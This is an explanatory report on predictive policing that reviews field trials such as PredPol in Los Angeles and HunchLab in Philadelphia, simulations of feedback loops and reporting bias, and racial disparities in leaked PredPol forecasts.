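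Errors in location data have affected prosecutions. In 2019 Denmark discovered that police software had dropped some records when converting data from phone operators, and that some data linked phones to the wrong masts. The authorities suspended the use of such evidence for two months, began reviewing about 10,700 court cases and released 32 people from custody. Nobody could rely on the location evidence in those people's cases until it had been checked, though some of them may have been guilty.

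Translation software is least reliable with the informal language people use in messages, such as slang, jokes, misspellings and private nicknames. Haaretz reported in 2017 that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" post as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Translation has improved a lot since then, but the volume of messages has grown too. Even with a 1% error rate, software would get the meaning of 1,000 of the Bedfordshire messages wrong.

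AI summaries add a further risk because the software may invent or omit details. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, explain that either mistake can distort a case. An invented detail in a witness statement might persuade prosecutors to charge someone on weak evidence. In a strong case, the defence might spot such a detail and use it to discredit an honest witness. Linking the software to source documents makes invented details less common but does not eliminate them.

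Police can catch false information in the software's output more easily than they can catch what it leaves out. A detective who doubts a flagged message can open the original and have a human translator check it. But if the software skips a message showing that a supposed threat was a joke, nobody has a reason to look for it. To estimate how much the software misses, police would have to read a random sample of the messages it did not flag.

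Being a contact in someone's phone is also very weak evidence of involvement in their crimes. Two dozen phones with 300 contacts each could connect up to 7,200 people and businesses to the Luton gang. Most would probably be relatives, neighbours, landlords and takeaways with no part in the thefts.

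## Do these tools reduce crime?

A forecast helps reduce crime only if it picks better places than an ordinary hot-spot map would, officers go to those places, their presence prevents offences, and offenders do not simply move elsewhere. Few trials have tested all four conditions together, and they most often omit the comparison with an ordinary map.

### What ordinary hot-spot policing achieves

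Police can reduce crime by concentrating on hot spots, with or without forecasting software. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019) reviewed 65 studies in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, written for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small but statistically significant. It was smaller, though still significant, in the 27 randomised trials, which are the most reliable because chance decides which places get the extra policing.

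In Minneapolis, 55 hot spots received about twice as much patrol as 55 others, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Foot patrols in Philadelphia cut violent street crime at their hot spots by 23%. In Dallas, crime fell by 21% at treated hot spots, but there was no significant difference across the wider police beats, so a clear drop in crime on one block may barely affect a district's figures.

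Braga and colleagues found that crime in the streets around policed hot spots was more likely to fall than to rise, contrary to critics' argument that hot-spot policing just moves crime nearby. An important exception was a trial in Bogotá covering 1,919 street segments. Intensive patrols there appeared to push property crime into nearby streets, where it rose by more than it fell in the targeted ones.

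Only seven of the review's 65 studies examined relations between police and residents, and only one included a formal cost-benefit analysis. Even so, hot-spot policing is fairly hard for forecasting software to improve on, because a department can do it with a map of last year's crimes.

### What the 7.4% in Los Angeles means

The best-known evidence for PredPol is a field trial that Mohler and colleagues ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received one of two maps, chosen at random. They used the aftershock model's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

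The design was good in several ways. The two kinds of map looked the same, and officers did not know there were two. The researchers also counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles across each whole division, so a crime that moved a few streets away would usually still have been counted.

The paper reports that patrols using the model's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, compared with an estimate of how much crime there would have been if officers had spent no time in the boxes. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, wrongly takes this to mean 7.4% less crime than with the analysts' maps, and rates the programme "Promising".

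Mohler and colleagues calculated it with a simple formula:

crimes per day = the division's level without box patrols + β × minutes spent in the boxes

β is the change in daily crime for each extra minute of patrol. On the model's days it was −0.00098, or about one crime fewer for every 1,000 minutes. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week, which is 7.4% of the 58.17 expected without patrols. On the analysts' days, β was −0.00047 and was not statistically significant.

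The model's result was statistically significant and the analysts' was not, but this does not prove that the model did better. The paper does not test the difference, though its figures allow a rough check. The two values of β differ by 0.00051, with a standard error of 0.00067. If the model's maps and the analysts' maps had worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 44% of the time.

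The random assignment also allows a more direct comparison, using crime totals in the paper.

| Division | Crimes per day, model's map | Crimes per day, analyst's map |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 8.73 | 8.93 |
| Southwest | 8.38 | 8.43 |

Overall, crime was about 1% lower on days with the model's map than on days with the analysts' maps. Given how much crime varies from day to day, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 7% reduction to a 5% increase. The trial therefore does not show that the model's map reduced crime more, but it was too small to rule out a modest advantage.

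The 7.4% figure is also weak because nobody assigned patrol time at random. Officers visited the boxes when they had time to spare, and they have less spare time on days with more crime, so patrol time and crime would move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented no crime. In Foothill and Southwest, patrol time also increased during the trial, so a seasonal fall in crime could have looked like an effect of the patrols.

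The estimated effect also seems too large. The model's boxes in Southwest had about 0.39 crimes a day when officers used the analyst's map and 0.32 when they used the model's. Yet the formula implies that an average day's patrol prevented about 0.6 crimes, more than the boxes would otherwise have contained. Either most of the reduction happened outside the boxes, or the estimate is too high. Mohler and colleagues suggest that offenders who see the police may lie low for hours, which could produce some wider effect, but the trial did not measure this separately.

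The authors also used the formula to project that patrolling the boxes would save $17.3 million a year across Los Angeles, compared with not patrolling them. Their ties to PredPol make independent replication more important, but are no reason to dismiss a randomised trial.

### Philadelphia's marked cars

Ratcliffe and colleagues, who had no financial stake in HunchLab, tested different ways for police to use its forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 Philadelphia police districts to four groups of five. The control group policed as usual, without the software. In the other three groups, officers heard at roll call which cells the software had selected, and two of those groups also had a car assigned to patrol the cells.

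The property crime phase ran on day shifts in the summer of 2015. The researchers then assigned the districts again and ran the violent crime phase in the evenings the following winter. The table compares crime in and immediately around the chosen cells with crime in the control districts.

| Police response | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Officers told about the cells | 11% higher | 56% higher |
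| Officers told, plus a marked car | 31% lower | 24% higher |
| Officers told, plus an unmarked car | 13% higher | 4% higher |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the 31% reduction ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. Braga and colleagues' review, published before the trial's journal article, lists the reduction as significant, but the article reports that it was not.

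The increases in violent crime are equally uncertain. The five control districts had only 24 violent crimes in the target areas during the phase, so a few extra robberies could produce a large percentage increase. Treating the 31% as a real benefit while dismissing the 56% as noise would be a mistake.

Officers did not always follow the plan. Researchers who rode along on 101 patrols found that at least half of the cars were in the target areas for a total of only about three and a half hours of the eight-hour shift. Arrests and breakdowns took some cars away. Officers also suspected that residents had learned to recognise the unmarked cars, which kept circling the same few blocks.

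Even a significant result for marked cars could have come from the extra car rather than the forecast, because the control districts did not get an extra car to patrol their ordinary hot spots. The districts where officers were only told about the forecasts are a closer test of the software alone, and they showed no sign of a benefit.

Property crime was also about 40% less likely in the eight hours after the marked cars left, but this difference was not statistically significant either. If the effect is real, it suggests that offenders did not simply wait for the patrol to end. The authors also cite interviews in which more than 130 offenders imagined seeing two police cars pass in a short time. Of these, 23% said they would give up for the day, and 63% said they would offend at another time or place. These answers support the idea that visible patrols influence offenders, but they also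 make displacement a serious possibility.

### Why small boxes make effects hard to detect

The Philadelphia trial recorded very few crimes. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) calculate its statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. Within the cells themselves, at least one property crime occurred on 3.3% of shifts in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. The marked-car rate was 60% lower, but with five districts and 90 days in each group, that means about six shifts with a crime compared with about 15.

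By the standard calculation, the trial had only about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result, even if marked cars really cut the rate by 60%. Simulations using the trial's own data put the chance at about 25%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

The title refers to Pope Francis, whose visit to Philadelphia in September 2015 took up police time and limited how long the property crime phase could run. Taylor and Ratcliffe found that doubling the phase's length would barely have helped. Using marked cars in 15 districts instead of five would have raised statistical power to 24%, and expanding Philadelphia to the size of London would have raised it to 32%. With target areas 15 times larger, it would have reached 85%, assuming crime increased in proportion and the patrols remained equally effective.

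That last assumption is optimistic, because one car has less effect when it patrols a larger area. Larger areas would also put many more residents under extra police attention. Taylor and Ratcliffe argue that any measure of success should include this burden.

The Philadelphia experiment had low statistical power, so its result is not proof of failure. But even a large percentage reduction does little for a city when there are very few crimes to prevent. In the five control districts, the cells and their surroundings had 68 property crimes over 90 daytime shifts. If marked cars prevented 31% of that number, they would have stopped about 21 crimes, or four per district. Each district would have used about 170 hours of car time per crime prevented, not counting any benefit after the shift ended.

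### Forecasts against ordinary maps

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the most direct test of whether forecasts improve on ordinary crime maps. Three districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime over the next month, and three similar districts received maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special patrols, so the main planned difference was how they chose where to patrol.

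RAND evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. The trial was small, and the researchers estimated that it could detect only a drop in crime of about 30% or more. They also suggested that the forecasts may have given officers little information beyond ordinary crime analysis. The predicted hot spots changed so little that staff decided to run the model monthly rather than weekly.

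The districts with forecasts also failed to follow a common plan. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on tactics, but the meetings never took place. One command, which covered two of the districts, used two-officer cars that did not answer routine calls. Its officers stopped people for minor violations or suspicious behaviour, asked them about local property crime, and searched those with warrants or serious records. The other command sent officers out alone, also had them answer calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

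In the first four months of the trial, property crime in one command's districts with forecasts was 35% lower than in its control districts, a statistically significant difference. A second command had no significant change. The first command put in about 2,000 officer hours per district over the trial, compared with about 1,200 in the second. By the end, monthly effort across the districts with forecasts had fallen by more than 60%, and the early reduction in crime had not lasted.

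The 35% reduction does not show that the forecasts caused it, because an equally determined team using an ordinary map might have done just as well over those few months. The figure also comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the trial, so it is more likely than the main result to be a chance finding. The forecast districts spent 6% to 10% less than the control districts on labour and vehicles, but this is a saving only if both groups would have spent the same amount without the forecasts.

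European evidence is similarly uncertain. A 2018 study by Dominik Gerstner evaluated a pilot in the German cities of Karlsruhe and Stuttgart of software that warned of further burglaries near a recent one. He concluded that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate, and that it was difficult to tell from the pilot whether the software had caused it. Burglary is a favourable test for such software because burglaries tend to occur near other recent ones.

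A project in Trafford, Greater Manchester, had much better results. According to Braga and colleagues, police increased patrols at high-risk times in 52 areas chosen with a risk map, and burglary fell by 45% to 53%. But police did not choose the areas at random, and the study did not measure whether burglars moved elsewhere. Crime also tends to fall on its own in hot spots chosen after an unusually bad period, which can make a programme look more effective than it was.

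### A large literature with few field tests

Few studies have tested predictive policing in the field, partly because testing a forecast on old records is much cheaper. *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing* (Lee, Bradford and Posch, 2024) reviewed 161 studies of place-based methods that combined several sources of data. Only six tested a police response in the field, and only three of those checked for crime displacement.

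The other 155 studies used past data. Of these, 134 presented a new forecasting model, and 130 of those reported favourable results. Researchers are more likely to publish a model that beats its rivals than one that does not, so these results are weak evidence of how an average model would perform. They also don't show whether officers could prevent the crimes a model predicts.

The evidence from the six field studies is weaker than the review suggests when it says that five showed some effectiveness. One of the five is the Philadelphia trial, whose 31% reduction the review wrongly describes as significant. Another tested traffic enforcement in Nashville, with no information about a control group. A third, in Cardiff, used hospital data to help prevent violence across the city. Serious injuries fell, but less serious ones rose.

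In Lowell, Massachusetts, police ranked places by emergency calls, adjusted the boundaries using officers' local knowledge, and designed a response for each place. Calls fell by 19.8%. This is good evidence for careful work at hot spots, but the method differed greatly from the software that companies sell as predictive policing.

A study in Indianapolis provides more support for using extra data. Police there directed patrols using a measure of "social harm" that combined crime records with drug overdoses and estimates of what crimes cost. Violent crime fell where they patrolled this way and did not move elsewhere, while patrols of ordinary crime hot spots had no significant effect. The study also found no disproportionate effect on arrests of minorities. Violent crime may have fallen because the overdose data identified places where a visible officer could do more good, but other cities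 would need to repeat the study before drawing that conclusion.

The review left out tools that use crime data alone, so it did not include the Los Angeles trial. In slides presenting their work, Lee and colleagues ask whether the proven benefits of these systems are strong enough to offset the concerns about them, and answer "Not there yet." They want police to show that a model using many data sources does better than one using only crime records before police get access to more personal information. This requirement is sensible because adding data is certain to reduce privacy and may bring no benefit. Four of the studies they reviewed added sources such as weather, hotel reviews or satellite images and found no clear improvement, at least for some types of crime.

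### The evidence for data platforms

Data-integration platforms are harder to evaluate than forecasts. Researchers can check a forecast by counting crimes at the predicted place and time. A platform may help with cases as different as a murder and a missing child, and a detective might have found the same record without it.

The most relevant study of software that links crimes for investigators is *Crime Is Terribly Revealing* (2020), by the economist Giovanni Mastrobuoni. It compares two police forces in Milan that took turns covering different parts of the city. Only one had software that connected robberies by the same offenders and predicted where they would strike next. Robbers had little reason to time their crimes around the rota, so it assigned robberies to the two forces almost at random. The force with the software solved a larger share of robberies.

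This is stronger evidence than a comparison of crime before and after police buy software. Robberies in Milan also fell after the software arrived, but other changes could explain that drop, so it is weaker evidence. The software also had a narrow task, and crimes by serial robbers who repeat their methods are unusually easy to link. The result may therefore not apply to a general platform that searches many kinds of records about many kinds of people.

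LASER, which relied partly on Palantir's software, more closely resembles today's platforms. Braga and colleagues include a study comparing 20 small reporting districts covered by the programme with 314 others. Monthly gun crime fell by 5% overall and by 7% where police targeted both places and people. But the districts were not randomly chosen, and LASER combined extra patrols with its lists and files, so the study cannot show how much the platform contributed.

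Researchers have also tested number-plate readers, which supply data to platforms. In two neighbouring US jurisdictions, patrols using the readers at 15 hot spots made no significant difference to car theft or total crime compared with 15 other hot spots. This is disappointing because plate readers should be best at finding stolen cars. But the trial lasted only two to three months and did not test whether stored scans help detectives solve crimes later.

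Live cameras are central to real-time crime centres, where staff watch video and other data feeds and pass information to officers on the street. Swedish studies of cameras that staff actively monitored had mixed results. In Malmö, public assaults fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. In two areas of Stockholm, sex offences fell by about 60%, compared with 18% in the control areas, but total crime fell by 15% and 26% in the two camera areas, less than the 28% fall in the control areas. These studies tested cameras rather than complete crime centres, and they did not measure whether police solved more cases.

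The claims for Nectar, Bedfordshire's platform, are even weaker evidence about crime. Domestic violence disclosures reportedly tripled, but without a comparison group, the increase could partly reflect extra staff, a backlog or a new policy. The figure also counts warnings, not assaults. Warnings could well prevent assaults, but the number of assaults could stay the same if the people warned had no safe way to leave.

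Whether time savings like those in the cash-machine case reduce crime depends on what detectives do with the time and how many of the resulting leads are sound. A force could find out by giving teams access to the platform in random order, then comparing solved cases, wrongful arrests and repeat violence between teams that have it and teams still waiting.

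## Can forecasts keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods?

A forecast can change where officers spend their time even if it does nothing to reduce crime, and what they find there becomes data for the next forecast. PredPol's model was adapted from one for earthquakes, where this problem does not arise. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens. Police have no comparable way to detect drug deals.

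### An urn with two colours of ball

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as an urn of coloured balls. In the model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B, and each recorded crime is a ball, red for A and black for B.

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the neighbourhood it stands for.
2. Put the ball back.
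3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat the next day with the updated urn.

The model's assumptions favour the police. Its officer finds crime at its true rate in both places and has no prejudice against either, so any distortion comes from the old records or from the cycle itself.

Suppose the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, and a patrol in either finds a crime one time in ten. The records hold 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because police used to search A more often. The officer has a 60% chance of going to A, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. Because the new records repeat the imbalance in the old ones, the expected split stays at 60–40 however long the process runs, although the correct split is 50–50.

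Individual runs vary around that average. The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. With 60 and 40 records at the start, 95% of runs settle with about 50% to 69% of patrols in A. With six and four, the range is about 30% to 86%, so a few chance finds early on can have a lasting effect. When crime is equal, the feedback loop preserves the initial bias on average, although critics often say that such loops make bias grow.

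Now suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B has 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, whatever the starting records. Each of B's balls is slightly more likely to lead to another being added, so B's advantage compounds.

This can take a very long time. If A starts with its 60–40 lead, B would need about 65,000 patrols to draw level, by a rough calculation, or nearly 180 years at one a day. Getting close to 100% would take far longer. For a gap this small, the lead A gained from biased records matters much more in practice than the eventual runaway.

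Patrols drift towards one area faster when the gap in crime is wider and the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with an urn model, using drug crime figures for two areas of Oakland, California, which started with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. They gave each ball, representing one record, a 1% chance of being removed each day. The first area had 56.7% of the estimated drug crime, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all the patrols. Discarding old records keeps the urn small, so each new record shifts the split further.

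### Always patrolling the top-ranked area

In the urn model, the random draw still sometimes sends the officer to the lower-ranked neighbourhood. Software such as PredPol shows only the top-ranked boxes on its maps, with no random draw.

If every patrol in the equal-crime case instead goes to the neighbourhood with more records, A gets them all. After 1,000 patrols, officers have found about 100 more crimes there, and the records stand at about 160 to 40, or 80% in A. After 10,000 patrols, A's share is about 96%. If the software also drops old records, B's 40 records eventually disappear and A has 100%.

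The top-ranked rule also prevents the police from discovering that they are wrong about which neighbourhood has more crime. Suppose B really has twice as much crime as A. Under the urn's rule, B would typically overtake A after about 550 patrols. Under the top-ranked rule, B never overtakes A, because no police go there to find the crime.

Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, tested PredPol's model on simulated crimes spread evenly and at random. They sent simulated police to the ten top-ranked areas, and clear hot spots formed within 48 days. When they stopped feeding patrol results back into the model, no hot spots appeared. They attribute the hot spots to the theory of crime behind the model. The decision to patrol only ten areas may matter just as much, since police would have missed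 most areas even if the model had rated them all equally.

### Giving less weight to crimes found on frequent patrols

Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that officers find, and a larger share of them in the places officers visit most. If the software sends police to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, it discards 60% of the crimes they find in A and 40% of those they find in B.

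If A and B had equal crime, 1,000 patrols split 60–40 between them would find about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The software would keep 40% of the records from A and 60% of those from B, leaving 24 from each. Because the new records are evenly split, they gradually move the forecast towards the true crime rates. If crime is unequal, the records kept are in proportion to the true rates.

The rule wastes data by discarding about half of all discoveries when patrols are split 60–40, and 82% when they are split 90–10. A department could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from frequently patrolled areas. Survey statisticians use this method when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. Both methods require police to record how likely they were to patrol each area and which crimes they discovered themselves. Neither method can help an area that officers never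 visit, because they discover no crimes there.

The researchers also applied the filter to the data going into PredPol's published model, leaving the model unchanged. Over 300 simulated years in Oakland, the unfiltered forecasts varied wildly from one run to the next. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but centred on the correct split.

Another solution is to change where the patrols go. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) describes a method that learns from arrests made during its own earlier deployments and provably overcomes the feedback loop. The method is designed to give two people who commit the same crime in different districts about the same chance of arrest.

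### How reports from the public weaken the loop

Burglary victims call the police whether or not there is a patrol nearby, so reports keep arriving from neighbourhoods where the forecast sends few patrols. Ensign and colleagues extended the urn model to include these reports. The table applies their formulas to the examples above and shows A's long-run share of patrols if it starts with 60 of the 100 records. The last column gives reported and discovered crime equal weight and assumes that both reflect the true crime rates.

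| Crimes found per 100 patrols | A's true share of crime | Patrols in proportion to records | Always the top-ranked area | In proportion, with the correction | In proportion, with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in A, 10 in B | 50% | 60% on average | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 in A, 11 in B | 48% | 0% | 100% | 48% | 46% |
| 10 in A, 20 in B | 33% | 0% | 100% | 33% | 27% |

Accurate reports prevent the extreme outcomes, but the neighbourhood with more crime still gets somewhat more than its share of patrols. In the researchers' simulations, PredPol's model did worse than the urn model and remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

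The size of the problem therefore depends on how much of the data comes from crimes that officers discover themselves. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that police hear about, and officers at the scene report about 6%. Those are averages, and drug possession is a major exception.

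### Drug crime in Oakland

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland. It estimated where drug offences happened by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but the areas around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and on low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas elsewhere.

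The researchers then had the algorithm forecast drug crime for every day of 2011. Following the forecasts would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. The software reproduced an imbalance already in the police records. There was no feedback loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records.

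In a separate test of the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest then kept growing. Because they chose the 20% themselves, the test shows which way the forecasts would move but not how far in a real city.

PredPol's defenders reply that the company did not forecast drug crime. The company said it used no data on drug offences, traffic citations or arrests, and Oakland never deployed its software. The Markup (2021) pointed out that the study did not examine any forecasts PredPol had issued to police. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) argues that most predictive policing systems rely on crimes reported by the public, so any feedback loop would favour places where residents call the police. Mohler co-founded PredPol,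 but the argument is limited but sound, and consistent with what the urn model implies about reports.

Lum responds in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's website. She and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check on police records, which is hard to find for other offences. She also defends counting drug users where they live. About 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. This defence is reasonable for possession but weaker for street dealing, which may be concentrated in a few places far from the customers' homes.

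Police and software makers have sometimes used forecasting for crimes other than those victims report. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Isaac and Lum cite an account in which police in Kent used PredPol for nuisance crimes and the software kept suggesting the same places. They add that teams led by Mohler and by HunchLab's lead data scientist won prizes in a federal forecasting contest whose categories included street crime, which covered drugs and prostitution.

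The Oakland study therefore provides good evidence of what would happen if police gave PredPol's software drug records, but little about its burglary forecasts. Brantingham and his co-authors accept much of this, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts switch to arrests or to offences that officers have discretion to pursue.

Biased enforcement can also lower the predicted risk of the group it targets. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) simulated biased searches using data from New York's stop-and-frisk programme. As police searched Black people more readily, a model predicting who would be both searched and found offending rated them as high risk more often. But a model predicting whether a search would find an offence, trained only on people who had been searched, rated them as lower risk. This is because searching more people on weaker grounds finds more offences in total but fewer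 per search. The study is about people, but forecasters of places have a similar choice between counting crimes and counting crimes per patrol.

### When some districts report less crime than others

Leaving out arrests weakens the feedback loop but does not make the remaining data neutral. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated a forecast that used only victims' reports. They based it on a 2014 survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime in the first half of the year and whether they had told the police.

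In the district of Usaquén, 18% of people had been victims of a crime, but only 13% of those had reported it. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those had reported it. Police would have heard from about 2.3 victims per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, so the district with more crime per person would have looked safer.

The researchers simulated six years of crimes to match the survey, then removed crimes at the rate they went unreported in each district. They trained a model much like PredPol's to pick the city's 50 riskiest one-kilometre squares each day. The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when the data included every crime. With only reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, a square needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy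 before the model would select it.

A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the cause was the data rather than the aftershock model. Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong squares because it scaled up every square in a district equally. A full correction would need separate surveys of hundreds of small areas. Surveys also usually record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

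The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, and the districts with too many predicted hot spots ranged from middle-class to poor. The pattern could differ in a city where reporting is more closely tied to income or race. Akpinar and colleagues had no data on race in Bogotá.

Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate the effects of patrols either, so their study shows a fixed bias rather than a feedback loop. A loop could still form if policing changes how willing people are to call. They cite American research which found that people report fewer crimes after officers stop or otherwise approach them, and that the effect is stronger among African Americans and poorer people. Heavy patrols could then reduce the number of reports from a neighbourhood without reducing crime, and the forecast would send officers elsewhere. Respectful policing might have the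 opposite effect, since *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites evidence that residents report more when they see the police as just.

Cities without a detailed survey can at least look for areas with unusual reporting patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's pattern with those of similar areas. An unusual pattern might be a reason to investigate, but according to the paper, it does not measure how much crime is missing from the records.

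### Forecasts against hot-spot maps in Baltimore

None of these studies compares the software with an ordinary hot-spot map, which uses the same police records and could also create a feedback loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues made that comparison in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (February 2026), using real crime records from Baltimore. They simulated 300 days starting in January 2019 with PredPol's published model and two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on a year or more.

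Each method assigned either 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods. The researchers used all types of crime in half of the simulations and only aggravated assaults in the rest. They also ran each version with and without reports from the public, which gave eight settings, and ran each setting 20 times. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Crimes that officers detected or the public reported went into the next day's forecast.

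PredPol's model did best on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to recorded crime in six.

However, its advantage tended to shrink. Police became more unevenly spread among neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol's model, compared with six with the one-month map and three with the longer map. The change was also fastest with PredPol's model on most measures. By the last day, the longer map was the most accurate in six of the eight settings. A city that tried the software for a few months might therefore choose it for good reasons and later find that a simpler map would have worked better.

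With all types of crime in the data, patrols in most settings drifted towards white neighbourhoods, contrary to what the Oakland study would suggest. With assault records alone, PredPol's model moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods. Despite the drift towards white neighbourhoods, Black neighbourhoods still received more police in total, on average, in most simulations. Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood, was the only one that all three methods commonly over-policed when they used data on all types of crime.

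The fairness results depend on treating Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. If those records exaggerate crime in Black neighbourhoods, a method that matches patrols to them will look fairer than it is. The researchers also gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, which leaves out the kind of bias found in Bogotá. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the fairness scores, because all three methods used the same flawed records.

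### From a simulation to a real city

Researchers can use a simulation to prove that a loop follows from certain assumptions and to compare methods under identical conditions. But the strength of the simulated loop depends on numbers they had to choose, such as Oakland's 20% or Baltimore's 50%, so the simulation can't establish how strong the loop is in a particular city. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) simulated a similar loop for its report *Bias in algorithms* (2022) and, as quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, admitted that a simple simulation "cannot reflect reality and all its complexities". Evidence of unequal policing in practice has to come from real forecasts, stops and arrests.

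In the simulations of Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore, patrols never prevent a crime, which is an important omission. If a visible patrol deters burglars, fewer victims in that area will call the police, and the area's ranking will fall. The feedback loop then runs in reverse, and the forecast may direct officers away from the area because their patrols were working. For drug possession, more patrols could deter some offences while uncovering others, so it is harder to predict whether the area's ranking would rise or fall.

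A police department could check its own forecasts for a feedback loop by sending a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas and recording what officers find per hour, separately from what the public reports. If officers find drugs as often on the random patrols as in the predicted areas, the forecast probably reflects where police have searched before. The random patrols would also provide some records from neighbourhoods that the software has stopped selecting.

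## What racial and social disparities have been found in practice?

Evidence from real forecasts and arrest records is much scarcer than evidence from simulations, and people on both sides of the argument tend to draw conclusions it doesn't support. Evidence that software sends patrols mostly to Black neighbourhoods does not show that it exaggerates crime there, or that police arrested anyone as a result, because each of these claims needs different data.

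| Claim | Data needed to test it |
|---|---|
| Predictions fall more heavily on some groups | The forecasts and a census |
| The gap is bigger than differences in crime would explain | The forecasts and a measure of crime that does not come from police records, such as a victim survey |
| The predictions change whom police stop or arrest | Logs of where officers went, records of stops and arrests, and comparable days or places without the forecasts |

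Anyone who obtains the forecasts can test for unequal targeting with public data. The other two claims are much harder to test, because few surveys can measure crime block by block and police rarely record what officers did with a forecast.

### The leaked PredPol forecasts

The largest collection of real forecasts became public by accident, through a link on the Los Angeles police website to an unsecured server that held PredPol's reports for dozens of police forces. Reporters from Gizmodo and The Markup downloaded the reports and kept those for the 38 US city and county agencies with at least six months of forecasts. They excluded forecasts dated outside each agency's period of use, which left more than 5.9 million from February 2018 to January 2021.

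The Markup matched each prediction to a census block group, an area that usually has between 600 and 3,000 residents. In each jurisdiction, it compared the residents of the 5% of block groups with the most predictions to the residents of the whole jurisdiction. The table shows how many of the 38 jurisdictions had a larger share of each group in the most-targeted block groups than overall. The counts are minimums because the reporters allowed for the census's margin of error.

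| Group | Places where the group was over-represented in the most-targeted areas |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| Asian residents | 13 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with incomes under $45,000 | 27 |
| Households with incomes over $200,000 | 8 |

The Markup's conclusion says that the most-targeted areas had a higher share of "Black or Latino residents" in 84% of places, a more striking figure. Judging by the separate counts, this seems to include any place where either group was over-represented. Even if each group had an independent 50% chance of being over-represented, 75% of places would count. The figures for white residents and for income are more convincing.

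Across the 38 places, block groups with more predictions tended to have larger shares of Black residents and low-income households and smaller shares of white residents, but the relationship was fairly weak. The median correlation with the number of predictions was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.27 for low-income households and −0.26 for white residents, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Some places had far larger gaps. In Salisbury, Maryland, at least 51% of residents in the most-targeted areas were Black, compared with at least 26% in areas with a middling number of predictions.

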